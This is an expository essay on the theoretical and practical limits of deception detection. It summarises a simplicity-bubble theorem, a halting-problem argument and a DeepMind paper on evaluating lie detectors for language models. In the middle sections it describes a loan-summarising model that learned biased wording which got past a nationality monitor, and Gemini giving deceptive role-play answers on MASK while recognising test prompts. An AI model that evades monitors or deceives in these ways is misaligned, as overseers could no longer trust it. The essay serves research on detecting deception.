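Some detectors learn patterns from examples. Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021), in *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems*, claim that sufficiently large datasets can mislead any program that learns this way. Their learner takes the available data and returns a model that predicts further data. They call a dataset "deceiving" if the model passes the learner's own performance tests on that data but fails them once new data arrive. A dataset can be deceiving in this sense by accident, without a sender.

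Suppose a program is given a dealer's records, and every machine in them is sound. The simplest model, that all his machines are sound, fits perfectly. If the programmers hold back some of the records to test the model, the test will only confirm it. Now suppose the dealer's later machines are sound or faulty as irregularly as coin tosses. A model that fits all the machines would need a long list of exceptions, and the early records contain no clue to what they are.

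In the theorem, the complexity of data or a model is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The proof constructs a large dataset that fits a simple model, then adds new data so that the best model of all the data is more complex than the learner, the original data and the simple model combined. A program cannot print anything much more complex than itself and its input together, so the learner cannot find the best model. Abrahão and colleagues call this situation a simplicity bubble.

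Programmers often justify preferring simple models by assuming that simple patterns are more common. The theorem builds in this assumption by supposing that data come from randomly written programs, so each extra bit in a dataset's shortest program roughly halves the dataset's probability. Even then, for every learner there is a deceiving dataset at least as probable, up to a constant factor, as any other particular dataset of the same size or larger.

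The theorem depends on several other assumptions:

- The learner always finishes and uses no truly random numbers.
- Its task is to predict values, although Abrahão and colleagues expect the result to extend easily to sorting things into categories.
- However well a model performs on the available data, some new data could make it fail the performance test.
- The available data must be at least as large as the largest number that a program about as long as the learner could print.

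No real dataset is large enough to satisfy the last assumption, because even a short program could in principle print a number greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Abrahão and colleagues leave open whether much smaller datasets could have the same effect.

The claim about probability is also weaker than it sounds. It compares one deceiving dataset with other single datasets, not with all of them together, so the deceiving dataset can be as likely as any other and still be unlikely to occur. The constant factor can also grow exponentially with the learner's complexity.

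With some kinds of data, deceiving datasets become vanishingly rare. For example, if each of the dealer's machines is sound with the same probability, independently of the others, the learner's estimate approaches the true rate. Abrahão and colleagues also suggest trusting predictions only when the data, or the best model of them, is not much more complex than the learner. They don't know whether this rule would exclude every deceiving dataset, and in practice complexity can only be approximated.

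The theorem concerns predictions about unseen data and gives no error rate for any actual detector, so none of this shows that a program cannot detect lies.

### A limit from the halting problem

A more direct limit follows from Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program, we can build an automatic seller that runs it and, only if it stops, tells a credulous buyer that a faulty machine is sound. A checker that could determine whether any given automatic seller will ever make a false claim could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

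This argument rules out a checker that is always right about every possible program. It still allows a checker for programs with a time limit, which can simply be run, or an exhaustive check of a very small game, like Sahbane, Ward and Åslund's shield. It also allows a useful but fallible detector, such as the buyer's alarm.

### Why a detector for language models is hard to test

The buyer could use her alarm because she knew its error rates. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that nobody can yet measure these rates convincingly for detectors of strategic deception in language models. It defines strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Measuring β requires examples in which a model is definitely doing this, and measuring α requires examples in which it definitely isn't.

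Wrong labels can make a detector look far better than it is. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95 per cent of the false statements a model makes while playing a role, 20 per cent of its real lies and 10 per cent of its honest statements. If 90 per cent of the statements labelled as lies in the test are role-play, the measured true-positive rate is 87.5 per cent. When one of our usual sellers says "sound" and the detector raises no alarm, a buyer who relies on that rate puts the chance that the machine is sound at 0.76. The correct figure is 0.33. These rates are invented, but the paper describes several ways such errors can arise.

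One difficulty in detecting deception is that a habit can look like a plan. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, that suggests a habit rather than a plan based on what the owner believes. It is harder to tell in the case of a model that summarised loan applications. Researchers rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor, but this could have been either a plan or a habit.

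A model may also treat the test as fiction. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about an incident at a secure facility, and the president asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK counts the answer as dishonest. When researchers asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, an answer it seldom gave for prompts from real users.

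A prompt may change what the model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. With MASK prompts, an instruction to stop role-playing almost always made Gemini identify itself correctly. A false statement such as "I am Qwen" may therefore be a sincere mistake, part of a role or a lie, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

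The paper recommends changing the situation slightly to see whether the behaviour changes. Shkolnikov did this when he varied what the trading system's manager knew. This test helps separate plans from habits, but it doesn't rule out role-play, because an actor playing a cheat would also hide more from a boss who didn't know.

An observer who knows what an animal wants and sees what it does can often infer what it believes. This inference is harder with language models because both their goals and their beliefs are uncertain. In a conversation, a model's only actions are its words, so an observer can't detect deception by comparing what it says with what it does.

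### Five ways around the problem

The paper examines five possible solutions and considers most of them useful, but none sufficient.

| Approach | Attraction | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements that the model disbelieves, whatever its aim | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still need to know what the model believes and whether fiction counts |
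| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive is clear evidence | The reasoning may not be faithful, and the detector may catch only plans that the model writes out |
| Train a model to hold or hide a chosen belief | Researchers know which belief they tried to instil | They must check that it took hold, which is harder if the model hides it |
| Study behaviour outside artificial tests | A model that uses tools can act against its own words | Each case has more possible explanations |
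| Train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises | This has worked elsewhere in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without clear examples of strategic deception |

Another weakness of the first approach, catching every knowing falsehood, is that it would miss a misleading truth unless someone asked the right question and the speaker lied in reply. This weakens the paper's suggestion that the approach would also catch every strategic deceiver, perhaps with the help of follow-up questions.

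The researchers are more hopeful about models that carry out tasks with tools, because their actions provide evidence that a conversation does not. They also want more work on how long a model's beliefs last when the context changes. They are pessimistic about the existing test cases, but they do not think detecting deception is impossible, since biologists have identified strategic deception in some intelligent animals.

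Even with perfect labels, a detector might not work on new kinds of lies. Many proposed detectors are "probes", classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They can generalise only if different lies have something in common inside the model. Interrogators have some success with people because liars tend to be under stress, but a person can lie without being stressed. The paper's extreme case is a program that looks up every answer in an enormous table. Some of its answers might be deceptive, but a probe would find nothing inside the program to distinguish them from the rest. A monitor with access to the right answers could still catch the false ones without looking inside the program.
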